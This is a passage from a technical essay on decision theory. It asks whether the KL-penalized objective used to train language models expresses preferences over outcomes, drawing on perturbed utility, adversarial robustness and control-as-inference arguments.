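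Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, studied a family of objectives that includes J. Their agent faces a menu of options and sets the probability p(z) of choosing each option z so as to maximize

Σ [ u(z) · p(z) − c(p(z)) ],

where u is a utility function and c is a strictly convex cost. They call this additive perturbed utility. J has this form if u(z) is r(z) + β log π0(z) and c(p) is β · p · log p. The link is familiar in work on language models: Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present the same objective, with a KL cost, as a case of perturbed utility.

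Fudenberg and colleagues also found the axioms that such choices obey. If an agent gives every available option some probability, and we can observe its choices from every menu of two or three options, then it fits the model exactly when its choices satisfy acyclicity. Among other things, acyclicity means that if the agent chooses x more often than y from one menu, it does so from every menu that contains both. An equivalent condition is ordinal IIA, a weaker form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that some rescaling of the choice probabilities makes the ratio between x and y the same in every menu that contains both. Despite the similar name, ordinal IIA is separate from the independence axiom, because it is about menus rather than mixtures.

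An agent that maximizes J meets the stricter, original form of the condition, in which the ratio is constant without rescaling, as long as the base policy keeps the same proportions among the remaining options. In the two-option example, the agent chooses A about 2.72 times as often as B. If we add a second A-button and keep the base policy uniform, the agent presses each A-button about 2.72 times as often as B, so the total probability of A rises to 84.5%. The constant ratio therefore causes the duplicate-button problem, and it holds even though the agent's choices break the independence axiom.

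An agent's choices do not reveal why it randomizes. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the same objective can describe an agent that is unsure of its own utility and mixes its choices to guard against a hostile Nature, or one that must make an effort to avoid errors. With the penalty used in J, an agent with no preference for mixing can also produce the same choice frequencies. It adds a fresh random number to the utility of each option, drawn from a Gumbel distribution whose spread is proportional to β, and then takes the option with the highest total. At each moment it is an ordinary maximizer, but its tastes fluctuate. The varied output of an AI system trained on J could therefore come from a preference for mixing or from fluctuating tastes. The evidence for a preference for mixing is the training objective, which gives the even lottery a higher score than A for certain.

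*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) presents a rival theory of deliberate randomization that excludes J. Its agent has a complete ranking of lotteries over final outcomes and mixes the options on a menu to reach the best lottery it can. The agent values randomizing only as a means to that lottery. It must also respect stochastic dominance, so it would always choose A from a menu of A and B. The main theorem also holds under other definitions of dominance. But under any definition the theorem allows, if A dominates B, A must also dominate every mixture of the two, and some of those mixtures score higher than A under J.

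The two theories also differ on regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu never makes the agent more likely to choose one of the others. Agents with additive perturbed utility always satisfy it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent in their theory must violate it in at least one case if the agent has a continuous ranking and randomizes for any reason beyond breaking ties. Violations can occur because a new option may complement an old one and make it useful.

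The pattern a KL penalty produces depends on which distribution it measures. Suppose the penalty applies to final outcomes, and the agent can choose between B and a ticket that gives A 70% of the time and B otherwise. It always takes the ticket, because sometimes choosing B would move it further from its ideal of getting A 73.1% of the time. If we add A to the menu, the agent can reach that ideal, and one optimal policy is to choose A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. The agent may therefore start choosing B, which it never chose before. If the penalty applied to the choice of menu item instead, adding A could only make the agent choose B less often.

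### Experiments on people

People sometimes choose to randomize. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, they told participants that each question would come three times in a row, yet 71% still gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide. Most of those who varied their answers said afterwards that they did so on purpose, often to hedge. Participants varied their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better.

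An agent that maximizes J gives some probability to every option that the base policy allows, even one that is plainly worse than another. There is some evidence that people do this too. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which participants could mix two sums of money, and more than 70% of their mixtures gave some probability to the smaller sum.

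It is less clear that people like the mixtures they make. Adeney had 900 participants mix two lotteries, then offered them a choice between their mixture and one of the originals. Someone who truly preferred the mixture should choose it outright. Fewer than 15% of the observations fitted this pattern, while about 75% fitted noisy choice, in which people choose the lottery they like better more often, but not always. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) are less inclined to blame noise. They replicated the persistent randomizing and found that it was associated with conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, and was not explained by task difficulty.

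Adeney's test would classify two versions of the agent in the two-option example differently. Each version first mixes A and B at 73.1% and 26.9%, then chooses between A and that mixture. If the penalty applies to final outcomes, the agent takes the mixture every time, like someone with convex preferences. If the penalty applies to the choice between the two items on offer, with an even base policy, the agent picks A 56.7% of the time, and the test classifies it as a noisy chooser. Only the first version has a stable preference for the mixture as a lottery over outcomes.

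An agent of that first kind has preferences over lotteries, but they are not expected-utility preferences, because no utilities assigned to A and B can make a mixture of the two better than both.

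## Trying to rewrite the penalty as an ordinary reward

J violates independence if A and B describe the outcomes completely and r measures their full value. A defender of the outcome reading can dispute both assumptions. The outcomes might include details that A and B leave out, or a utility function other than r might already contain the penalty. The penalty might also stand for something an ordinary agent would care about, such as effort or the risk of pursuing the wrong reward.

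### Folding the penalty into the reward

The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages under π, so we can combine them. Define

r′(x) = r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π0(x) ).

The average of r′ under π is exactly J. Korbak and colleagues write the objective this way, which makes it look like the expected reward of ordinary reinforcement learning. But r′ depends on π, so the same outcome has a different value under each policy. In the two-option example, with an even base policy and β = 1, the values are:

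| Probability of A | r′(A) | r′(B) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.412 | 1.609 | 0.532 |

An agent that took the first row as its fixed reward would always choose A, and one that took the last row would always choose B. The middle row comes from the best policy, but it gives A and B the same value. An agent with that fixed reward would have no reason to prefer the 73.1% mixture to any other policy, including always choosing B.

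The same thing happens with any reward and any base policy. The best policy is proportional to π0 · exp(r/β), and substituting it into the formula for r′ gives every outcome the same value, the highest J attainable. Freezing r′ at the best policy therefore erases all information in r about which outcomes are better. For a language model, a correct proof and gibberish would get the same frozen reward.

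The numbers in the table are Machina's local utilities plus β, so r′ can guide small policy changes. Training programs that subtract a log-ratio penalty from the reward use this by treating r′ as fixed while they compute the next update. This ignores how r′ changes with the policy, but the error averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The program has to compute r′ again after each update.

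Only the linear part of J can be written as a fixed reward, r(x) + β log π0(x). That reward omits the entropy term, which makes the agent randomize.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that calling this training reinforcement learning merely redescribes it. The description is correct if the reward is r′, but it gives no reason for choosing r′. They prefer to see the training as Bayesian inference.

### Why no fixed utility function favours a mixture

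A better choice of reward than r′ would not help. Under any fixed utility function, the value of a mixture of A and B is a weighted average of their values, so the mixture cannot be better than both.

Proposition 1 of *Infrafunctions Proofs*, a set of proofs published online, extends this to any bounded utility function on a compact space of options, which includes every finite set. It shows that a probability distribution has the highest expected utility exactly when all its probability is on options with the highest utility. If any probability were on a worse option, moving it to a best one would raise the expected utility. A distribution over only the best options already has the highest possible expected utility.

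If a mixture is optimal, each option in it is therefore just as good alone, so an agent with a fixed utility function may randomize but never has to. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) make the related point in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that expected utility always allows at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. The proposition also covers random environments, because u can stand for an option's expected utility. But it assumes that an option's value does not depend on how likely the agent was to choose it.

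### Adding the policy to the outcome

The defender can drop that assumption by making the policy part of the outcome. The outcome "A" then becomes "A, chosen by a policy that picks A 73.1% of the time". If we give each such outcome the value r′, then r′ is a fixed utility function over these outcomes, and its expectation is J.

This also removes the conflict with independence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent follows the policy "always A" or the policy "always B". The coin toss and the even policy both give A or B with equal probability, but their outcomes now have different labels. The coin toss is worth −0.193, the average of the scores for "always A" and "always B", while the even policy is worth 0.5. This difference is consistent with independence because the two lotteries have no outcomes in common.

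However, the same method works for any behaviour. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that one can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal. For example, we could assign a utility of 1 to every outcome labelled with the policy the agent follows, and 0 to all others. No behaviour could then count as evidence against the claim that the agent maximizes expected utility, so we can't use the claim to predict anything. We can predict from the formula for J that the agent will choose A 73.1% of the time, but calling J an expected utility adds nothing to that prediction.

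The larger set of outcomes also includes impossible ones, such as "B, chosen by a policy that never picks B". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require the agent to rank lotteries over these too, and no choice could reveal such a ranking.

Sometimes it matters how a choice is made. A parent with one sweet and two children may toss a coin because fairness is part of what the parent wants. This explanation is meaningful because we can check it independently, for instance by asking whether the parent would accept a rigged coin. By contrast, a user who receives a reply from a language model gets the same text whether the model gave it a probability of 1% or 90%.

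The case for the outcome reading is stronger if we consider many replies together. Developers may want variety across a thousand conversations, and the proportions of different replies are a fact about the world. Suppose the outcome is the whole collection of replies, and its utility is J calculated from the observed proportions. In the two-option example, the best collection of 1,000 choices contains 731 As and 269 Bs. An agent that could coordinate all its choices would produce those numbers and would not need to randomize. Copies of the agent that cannot coordinate could each choose A with probability 0.731, which would lower the expected utility by only about 0.0005. Randomizing would then be a means of satisfying a real preference over outcomes. But that preference is about collections, whereas J is highest for the mixture even if the agent will only choose once.

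### Treating the penalty as a real cost

An outcome can also include the energy or time a choice uses, which can be measured, unlike a label naming the policy. In one case from control theory, the KL penalty equals the energy used. Todorov (2009) studied systems that move randomly even when nobody controls them. The cost of each step is a cost for the current state plus the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled movements. Suppose noise moves a particle by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, and a motor adds a push of size u. The KL divergence between the movements with and without the push is u²/(2σ²). If the motor uses energy c · u², setting β = 2cσ² makes the penalty, β times the KL divergence, equal to that energy.

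More generally, according to *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge*, the KL cost in linear systems with noise equals the expected squared control input over time, a conventional measure of control effort. The paper applies the KL cost to changes between brain states, but says its physical meaning there is still unclear. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* also uses a KL cost in a model of planning, to measure how far the agent departs from a default policy.

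Other researchers treat the divergence as the cost of processing information. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability p of the result, is higher for less probable results, and adds up over successive steps. They show that only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three assumptions.

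They connected this to physics through Landauer's principle, which relates information to energy. Compressing a gas of one molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature T takes −kT · log p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat. The same formula applies to setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions, but each has its own, larger conversion factor in place of kT.

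The cost can be something other than energy. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the KL term as either a general stand-in for processing costs or a physical limit on the information that can reach the part of the system that acts. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) uses it as the cost of acquiring information, measured relative to the decision-maker's prior beliefs. If the prior is uniform, the resulting choices follow the logit rule, a standard economic model of noisy choice. The agent in the two-option example follows this rule when it picks A with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%.

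Ortega, Braun and colleagues explain the penalty as the effort of searching. Their agent draws options from the base policy until it accepts one. It accepts an option with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available. In the two-option example, it always accepts A and accepts B 36.8% of the time. It therefore accepts 68.4% of draws and needs 1.46 draws on average. It ends up with A 73.1% of the time, as under the best policy.

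The penalty is related to the logarithm of this number. The logarithm of 1.46 is 0.380, of which 0.111 is the KL divergence and 0.269 is the reward the agent gives up by sometimes accepting B. In general, the highest attainable J equals r_max minus β times the log of the expected number of draws. Electricity costs, however, are proportional to the number of draws, so drawing a thousand replies and keeping one would cost a thousand times as much as drawing one.

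A KL penalty represents a real loss only if some resource is used up in proportion to the divergence, and β is the value of the resource used per unit of divergence. In the motor example, the noise and the motor determine β. In language-model training, developers choose β, so the penalty is a training device with the same formula as a real loss.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues also argue that an agent with limited resources cannot simply include a penalty for deliberation in its objective. Reward minus that penalty is just another objective, and maximizing it takes further deliberation, which would need its own penalty, leading to an infinite regress. They propose instead that the agent tries to maximize its original utility but runs out of resources at an unpredictable point. To an outside observer, it appears to be maximizing utility minus a penalty. On this account, the agent has ordinary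 preferences over outcomes, and J only describes where it stopped.

A simple learning rule with no penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent starts from the even base policy, and each update multiplies the probability of every option by exp(0.1 · r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After 10 updates, it picks A 73.1% of the time, the same as the best policy for J at β = 1. After 100 updates, it picks A more than 99.99% of the time, whereas an agent that maximizes J with β = 1 would stay at 73.1% however long it trained. We can therefore distinguish a limitation from a preference by giving the agent more resources. When developers put the penalty into the training objective, more training brings the model closer to the mixture, so a lack of resources cannot explain why the mixture is the target.

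### Treating the penalty as caution about the reward

In the two-option example, A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but a reward model might have scored them incorrectly. An agent that suspects this has a reason to hedge. Ortega and Lee showed that for a single decision, maximizing J is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary that changes the rewards after seeing the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues extended the result to decisions over many steps and worked out which changes the adversary can make.

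The adversary subtracts an amount Δr(x) from the reward of each outcome, and a negative amount is an increase. With a KL penalty, its changes must satisfy

Σ π0(x) · exp( Δr(x)/β ) ≤ 1.

It can lower the reward of some outcomes only if it raises the reward of others. J(π) is the lowest expected reward that it can leave to policy π. To see why, take any changes that satisfy the constraint. The average of Δr under π, minus β · KL(π‖π0), equals β times the average under π of

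log( π0(x) · exp(Δr(x)/β) / π(x) ).

Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the log of the sum in the constraint, and that log is at most zero. So the adversary can take away at most β · KL(π‖π0). It takes away exactly that much by choosing Δr(x) = β · log(π(x)/π0(x)), which lowers the reward most for the outcomes whose probability the policy has increased by the largest factor.

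Subtracting this Δr from r gives the same r′ as before. Against the best policy, the adversary lowers A's reward by 0.380 and raises B's by 0.620, so both become 0.620. Ortega and Lee compare this to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent among the options it mixes. The agent still prefers the mixture when A and B have become equally good because the adversary's changes depend on the policy. If the agent moved to 90% A, the adversary would respond with different changes and reduce the agent's expected reward to 0.532. If the agent always chose A, its expected reward would fall to 0.307.

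Under any changed reward that satisfies the constraint, a policy earns at least its original J. The 73.1% mixture, for example, earns at least 0.620. If A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1.1, which the constraint allows, the mixture earns 0.661, while always choosing A earns 0.5.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated the multi-step version in a small grid world, where an agent gained 5 for collecting a reward pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. When the agent was next to the goal, the worst-case adversary reduced the reward for stepping towards it and raised the reward for stepping towards the water. A large penalty protected the agent against a stronger adversary but lowered the value of the objective. With a small penalty, the agent behaved almost as if there were no adversary.

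The guarantee covers only some kinds of error. The constraint prevents the changes from lowering the average reward under the base policy, so the guarantee does not apply if the reward model overrates the base policy's own output on average. The adversary can also lower an outcome's reward by at most β · log(1/q), where q is the outcome's probability under the base policy. For A this limit is 0.693 at β = 1 and 0.069 at β = 0.1. If A is actually as worthless as B, its reward is too high by 1, which is more than either limit, and the mixture earns nothing. The limit is higher for outcomes that are rare under the base policy, which suits the concern that reward models make their worst mistakes on unusual text. But for a given β, it depends only on how rare a text is, not on what is wrong with it.

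Randomizing also helps only because the adversary moves before the agent draws an outcome. If the adversary could wait for the draw and then lower the reward of whichever option came up, it could bring A down to almost 0.307 and B to almost −0.693, and the agent would do best to choose A every time. The assumption that the adversary moves first fits a reward model whose errors do not depend on the particular draw, but not a person who finds new ways to exploit a system after seeing its replies.

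The set of errors an agent guards against also depends on how we write the objective, even when its ranking of policies stays the same. With two options and an even base policy, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus adds 0.693 to every policy's score and leaves their order unchanged. But Brekelmans and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus, the worst-case adversary never lowers a reward. The best policy has a guarantee of 1.313, more than either A or B originally paid, because the guarantee covers only reward functions that pay more than the original, and not the original itself.

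### Every concave score is a worst case

The adversarial reading is an instance of a general theorem in *Infrafunctions Proofs*. The theorem applies when the options again form a compact space and the score for probability distributions over them is concave, as J is, and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that when a sequence of distributions approaches a limit, the score at the limit is at least as high as any value the scores approach. Each such score, called an infrafunction, corresponds to a set of utility functions, and a distribution's score is its lowest expected utility across the set. The set is closed and convex, and if it contains one function, it also contains every continuous function that is at least as high everywhere.

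The two-option example shows why this works. On a graph of J against the probability of A, any utility function for A and B is a straight line from u(B) at the left end to u(A) at the right. J is concave, so its curve touches each of its tangent lines at one point and lies below it everywhere else. J at each probability is therefore the value of the lowest tangent there. The tangent at 0.9 runs from 1.609 on the left to 0.412 on the right, which are the values of r′ in the table above. The proof uses the same idea in higher dimensions, with planes in place of lines. For J, the matching set is exactly the set of reward functions that satisfy the adversary's constraint.

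The theorem applies to so many scores that it provides little evidence about why anyone chose a particular one. For example, a penalty equal to the squared difference between 20% and the agent's probability of choosing A would also have a matching set of utility functions, even if nobody had thought about errors in the reward. Anyone who justifies a KL penalty as caution therefore has to argue that its matching set resembles the errors the reward is likely to contain.

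Other assumptions about errors lead to other ways of randomizing. *Infrafunctions Proofs* also analyses an agent that knows only that its true utility function is within a certain distance of the stated one. If that distance is the average size of the error under the base policy, the best response is quantilization, which means sampling from the base policy's highest-scoring outputs, such as the top 1%. A quantilizer keeps the base policy's relative probabilities within that group, whereas under a KL penalty an output's probability relative to the base policy keeps rising with its reward.

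Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to make an agent prefer a mixture. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance to the original rewards, 1 for A and 0 for B, and a 40% chance to the alternative rewards, 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B. An expected-utility maximizer would average them, getting 0.8 for A and 0.44 for B, and would always choose A. An average of utility functions is itself a utility function, so Proposition 1 applies to it, and no mixture can be strictly best. The agent prefers the 73.1% mixture only if it judges each policy by the worst reward function in the set. Each function in the set expresses an ordinary preference over outcomes, but which one is worst depends on the policy, so no single one can replace J.

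## Whether the Bayesian-inference reading removes the conflict

Since no fixed reward can replace the penalty, a defender of J may turn to the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues prefer. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It multiplies the probability of each possibility before the evidence (the prior) by how probable that possibility made the evidence (the likelihood), then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the revised probabilities (the posterior). In the Bayesian reading, the base policy is the prior, the reward supplies the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior.

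The Bayesian reading might explain the preference for mixtures. A posterior usually spreads its probability over several possibilities, so a policy that approximates one should too.

### Deriving the target distribution and the soft value

Define a constant Z and a distribution π*, called the target distribution:

Z = Σ π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β ),

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

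r(x) = β log Z + β log( π*(x) / π0(x) ).

Now substitute this into the definition of J, which averages r(x) − β log(π(x)/π0(x)) under π. The base policy cancels, leaving β log Z plus the average of β log(π*(x)/π(x)). That average is −β times a KL divergence, so

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

This identity, which also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), holds for every policy that never produces an outcome the base policy can't produce. The divergence from π* is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. The maximum of J is β log Z, called the soft value. It behaves like a smoothed maximum, approaching the highest available reward as β shrinks and the base policy's average reward as β grows.

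In the two-option example, with an even base policy and β = 1, A has a weight of 0.5 · e = 1.359 and B has a weight of 0.5, so Z = 1.859. Dividing each weight by Z gives the earlier probabilities of 73.1% for A and 26.9% for B. The policy that always chooses A is 0.313 nats from π*, so it scores log Z − 0.313 = 0.620 − 0.313 = 0.307, as before.

A language model has too many possible replies to compute Z. Training instead adjusts the model's parameters to raise J, which brings π closer to π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means replacing a posterior they cannot compute with the closest distribution in a family they can work with.

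### The case for the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model is a generative model, which should produce a range of outputs, whereas reinforcement learning treats it as a policy that should find the best action. They attribute distribution collapse to this mistake and argue that the KL penalty corrects it by changing the objective from maximizing reward to approximating a target distribution. They concede that one might want only the best output in translation or summarization, but they consider the full distribution useful even there, because developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty and because the most probable output is often poor.

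The Bayesian reading also separates modelling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is producing outputs that follow it. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse. Its developers could choose a target that gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. They could then train a model to match this target, or draw texts from the base model and discard those that contain curses. If the system behaves badly, they can ask separately whether they chose the wrong target or approximated it poorly.

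*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to improve language-model agents without access to their parameters. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel and uses a learned estimate of future reward to drop weak attempts and duplicate strong ones, which approximates sampling from π* without training the agent. It outperformed prompting on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks and, with enough computation, models trained with GRPO.

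Korbak and colleagues' last argument is that reward maximization without divergence minimization makes language models degenerate, while divergence minimization without reward maximization works well. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes KL(π*‖π), with the two distributions exchanged. That divergence is an average over the target distribution, not over the model being trained, so it is not an expected reward. The method's results were comparable to those of training with J, and they concluded that J succeeds because it minimizes a divergence.

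The first half of this argument has weakened since 2022, because developers now train many reasoning models successfully without the KL penalty. There are also other ways to prevent collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, but describes the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure. It proposes instead dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability.

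The second half depends on which divergence training minimizes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the direction used in J, KL(π‖π*). This divergence can be fairly small even when the policy gives little probability to some outputs that are likely under the target, whereas KL(π*‖π) penalizes such omissions heavily. The difference matters whenever the model cannot match the target exactly.

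Even if the double dissociation were fully convincing, it would show only which part of the objective makes training work, not whether J expresses preferences over outcomes.

### The ranking of policies stays the same

The two formulas for J are equal for every policy, so the second violates any axiom that the first violates. The even lottery is 0.120 nats from the target π* and A for certain is 0.313 nats from it, so the even lottery still ranks higher. The Bayesian reading changes only the explanation for this ranking. On that reading, A for certain ranks lower because it is a worse approximation of π*, not because A is a bad outcome.

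The reward also loses its separate role. Apart from a constant, J now depends on the reward and the base policy only through π*, and different combinations can produce the same π*. At β = 1, for example:

| Base probability of A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Target probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 0.731 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.197 | 0.731 |

Agents with these three objectives rank all policies in the same order, even though by reward alone the first agent prefers A, the second is indifferent, and the third prefers B. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't show which outcome is better, whereas an expected-utility maximizer's ranking of lotteries does.

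The Bayesian reading thus replaces the question of which outcomes are good with the question of which distribution is the target. An answer to the second question is a preference over policies. This need not be a problem for Korbak and colleagues, who want language models to have the right distribution, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use their argument to defend the outcome reading.

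Even if π* is read as a belief about outcomes, such as a 73.1% probability that A is the better option, uncertainty about which option is better is no reason to mix them. If choosing the better option is worth 1 and choosing the other is worth 0, always choosing A yields 0.731 on average, while choosing A 73.1% of the time yields only 0.607. The agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how confident to be in A, but it needs some further reason to match its choices to that confidence.

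*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) develops a version of this idea in which the uncertainty is about policies. Each deterministic policy gets a probability proportional to exp(expected reward), and the agent draws one policy and follows it. For a single choice with a uniform base policy and β = 1, this gives the same probabilities as maximizing J.

Tolpin shows that the two approaches can differ when the agent returns to the same state. Suppose it can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue for no reward, which brings it back to the same choice half the time and otherwise ends the episode. Tolpin's agent continues 26.9% of the time, because a policy that always continues gets no reward. The agent that maximizes J continues 34.7% of the time, because it can choose differently if it returns. Tolpin's approach scores each policy by its ordinary expected reward, but drawing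 a policy at random still yields less reward on average than following the best one.

### What the evidence is

Bayesian inference normally starts from an observation. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (Hammoud, 2026) analyses methods that combine a forecast with new measurements, as weather services do. The updated distribution minimizes the average of −log(likelihood of the measurement) plus the KL divergence from the forecast. This is equivalent to maximizing J with β = 1 and the log-likelihood as the reward. The measurement really happened, and the instrument's accuracy determines the likelihood.

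For an agent that maximizes J, the evidence usually comes from a framework called control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out in detail. The framework adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that the behaviour was optimal, and stipulates that

p(O = 1 | x) = exp( r(x)/β ),

after shifting all rewards so that none is above zero. Conditioning the base policy on O = 1 then gives π*. Levine grants that the formula may look arbitrary at first and justifies it by the posterior it produces. Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood".

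In the two-option example, the shifted rewards are 0 for A and −1 for B, so O = 1 has a probability of 1 given A and 0.368 given B. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.184), or 73.1%. But nobody has observed O = 1. The developers assume it because they want the agent to behave as if it were true. A real observation could also have been O = 0, in which case the agent would choose B every time under the same model, but training never uses that case.

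In some cases O does correspond to a real event. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the target is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. At β = 0.1, the likelihood is that probability raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all approved the text. The penalty weight therefore determines how much evidence the agent appears to have. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading so far offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

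Hammoud states more generally that KL-penalized control recovers a Bayesian posterior only if the base dynamics, cost, penalty weight and set of available policies all match the inference problem. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error between an estimate and a measurement, and the instrument's errors are normally distributed. The best policy, π*, is then the correct posterior only if β equals twice the variance of those errors. With any other β, π* is still a well-defined distribution, but it puts the wrong weight on the measurement.

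Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when π* is literally a posterior within one fixed probability distribution that covers both the agent's actions and the signals it receives. For a single decision with nothing left to follow, this requires that

r(x) − V = β · log( P(x|z) / P(x) ),

where z is the signal, V is the soft value, P(x) is the base policy and P(x|z) is the policy after the signal. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information between x and z, which measures how much more probable the signal makes that action. The reward can then change behaviour only to the extent that the signal carries information about the action.

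One can always meet this condition for a single decision by inventing a variable like O. It is harder to meet when several real signals share a base policy, because the posteriors, averaged over all possible signals, must equal the prior. Suppose half of an agent's users give A a reward of 1 and the other half give it a reward of 2, while B is always worth 0. With an even base policy and β = 1, the target probabilities of A for the two groups are 73.1% and 88.1%. Their average is 80.6%, but the prior is 50%, so learning a user's group cannot account for both updates. A separate O for each group would restore the Bayesian form, but only by stipulating the evidence again.

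Passing Ortega's test does not restore the independence axiom either. Ortega notes that even when π* is a true posterior, preferences over random policies are generally not linear in mixtures unless outcomes are described as including the effort of processing information. The absolute level of the rewards also remains undetermined, because adding the same amount to every action's reward in a given situation does not change the policy.

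### The Dutch-book argument for Bayes' rule

The Dutch book argument that rational agents must update by Bayes' rule may seem to support J. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee it a loss. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis showed how to construct one against an agent that plans to update in any other way.

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 50% and believes that, if it rains, there is an 80% chance that the match will be cancelled. By Bayes' rule, it should give cancellation a probability of 80% once it learns that it is raining. Instead it plans to move to 60%. A bookmaker who knows this plan can proceed as follows:

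1. Sell the agent a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the match is cancelled, with a full refund if it does not rain. The agent considers this price fair.
2. Offer an even bet in which the agent wins 10 cents if it rains and loses 10 cents if it does not. The agent considers this fair too.
3. If it rains, buy the ticket back for 60 cents, which is now the agent's own valuation.

The agent loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If it rains, the agent loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 on the bet. If it stays dry, the ticket is refunded and the agent loses 10 cents on the bet.

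The argument constrains the agent's beliefs about rain and cancelled matches. It assumes that the agent wants money but does not restrict what else it may want. An agent that always chooses A and one that chooses A 73.1% of the time can both hold perfectly Bayesian beliefs. The probabilities in π describe how often the agent makes each choice, not the prices at which it would buy tickets. A bookmaker also could not settle a bet on O, because no observation reveals its value. Arguments that constrain preferences directly, such as money pumps, need to be considered separately.

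### Exact conditioning in a random environment

In text generation, conditioning the base policy on O = 1 gives the policy that maximizes J. Levine shows that the two policies can differ when the environment is random. Suppose an agent has β = 1 and a base policy that picks each of two options half the time. One option gives a guaranteed reward of 1, and the other gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second option's average reward is 0.3.

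Exact conditioning weights each option by the average of exp(reward). Penalized control, which maximizes J, weights it by exp(average reward):

| | Exact conditioning | Penalized control |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the gamble | 0.1 · e³ + 0.9 = 2.909 | exp(0.3) = 1.350 |
| Weight of the certain reward | 2.718 | 2.718 |
| Probability of choosing the gamble | 52% | 33% |
| Average reward | 0.638 | 0.768 |

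The base policy earns 0.65 on average, so exact conditioning leaves the agent slightly worse off than not updating. Conditioning on a good result changes the probabilities of everything that could have contributed to it, including luck. If the agent gambled, conditioning on O = 1 raises the probability that the gamble succeeded from 10% to 69%. The agent's choices would make sense if it could influence the gamble's outcome, but it can only choose whether to gamble.

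Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the same effect in training methods that imitate successful attempts. Selecting successful attempts also selects for "lucky draws" from the environment, which an agent cannot reproduce by copying the actions. But Russo proves that this kind of imitation never lowers the probability of success. This is consistent with the example above, where "success" means O = 1 and has probability proportional to exp(reward). Exact conditioning lowers the average reward in that example, but it raises the average of exp(reward) from 2.813 to 2.817.

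Levine's solution requires the approximating distribution to keep the environment's true probabilities, so that only the agent's own choices can change. The inference problem then leads back to J. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes another correction, an added entropy term that turns the inference back into maximizing expected reward. Both corrections are sensible, but they come from the prior judgement that an agent should not plan on luck, rather than from Bayes' rule.

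The derivation at the start of this section still works in a random environment if we apply it to complete histories, meaning the agent's choice and its result. But no policy can then reach the target posterior, because that would require control over the environment. In the gamble example, log Z for complete histories is 1.034, while the highest attainable J is 0.710. The best policy is therefore only an approximation, 0.324 nats from the posterior.

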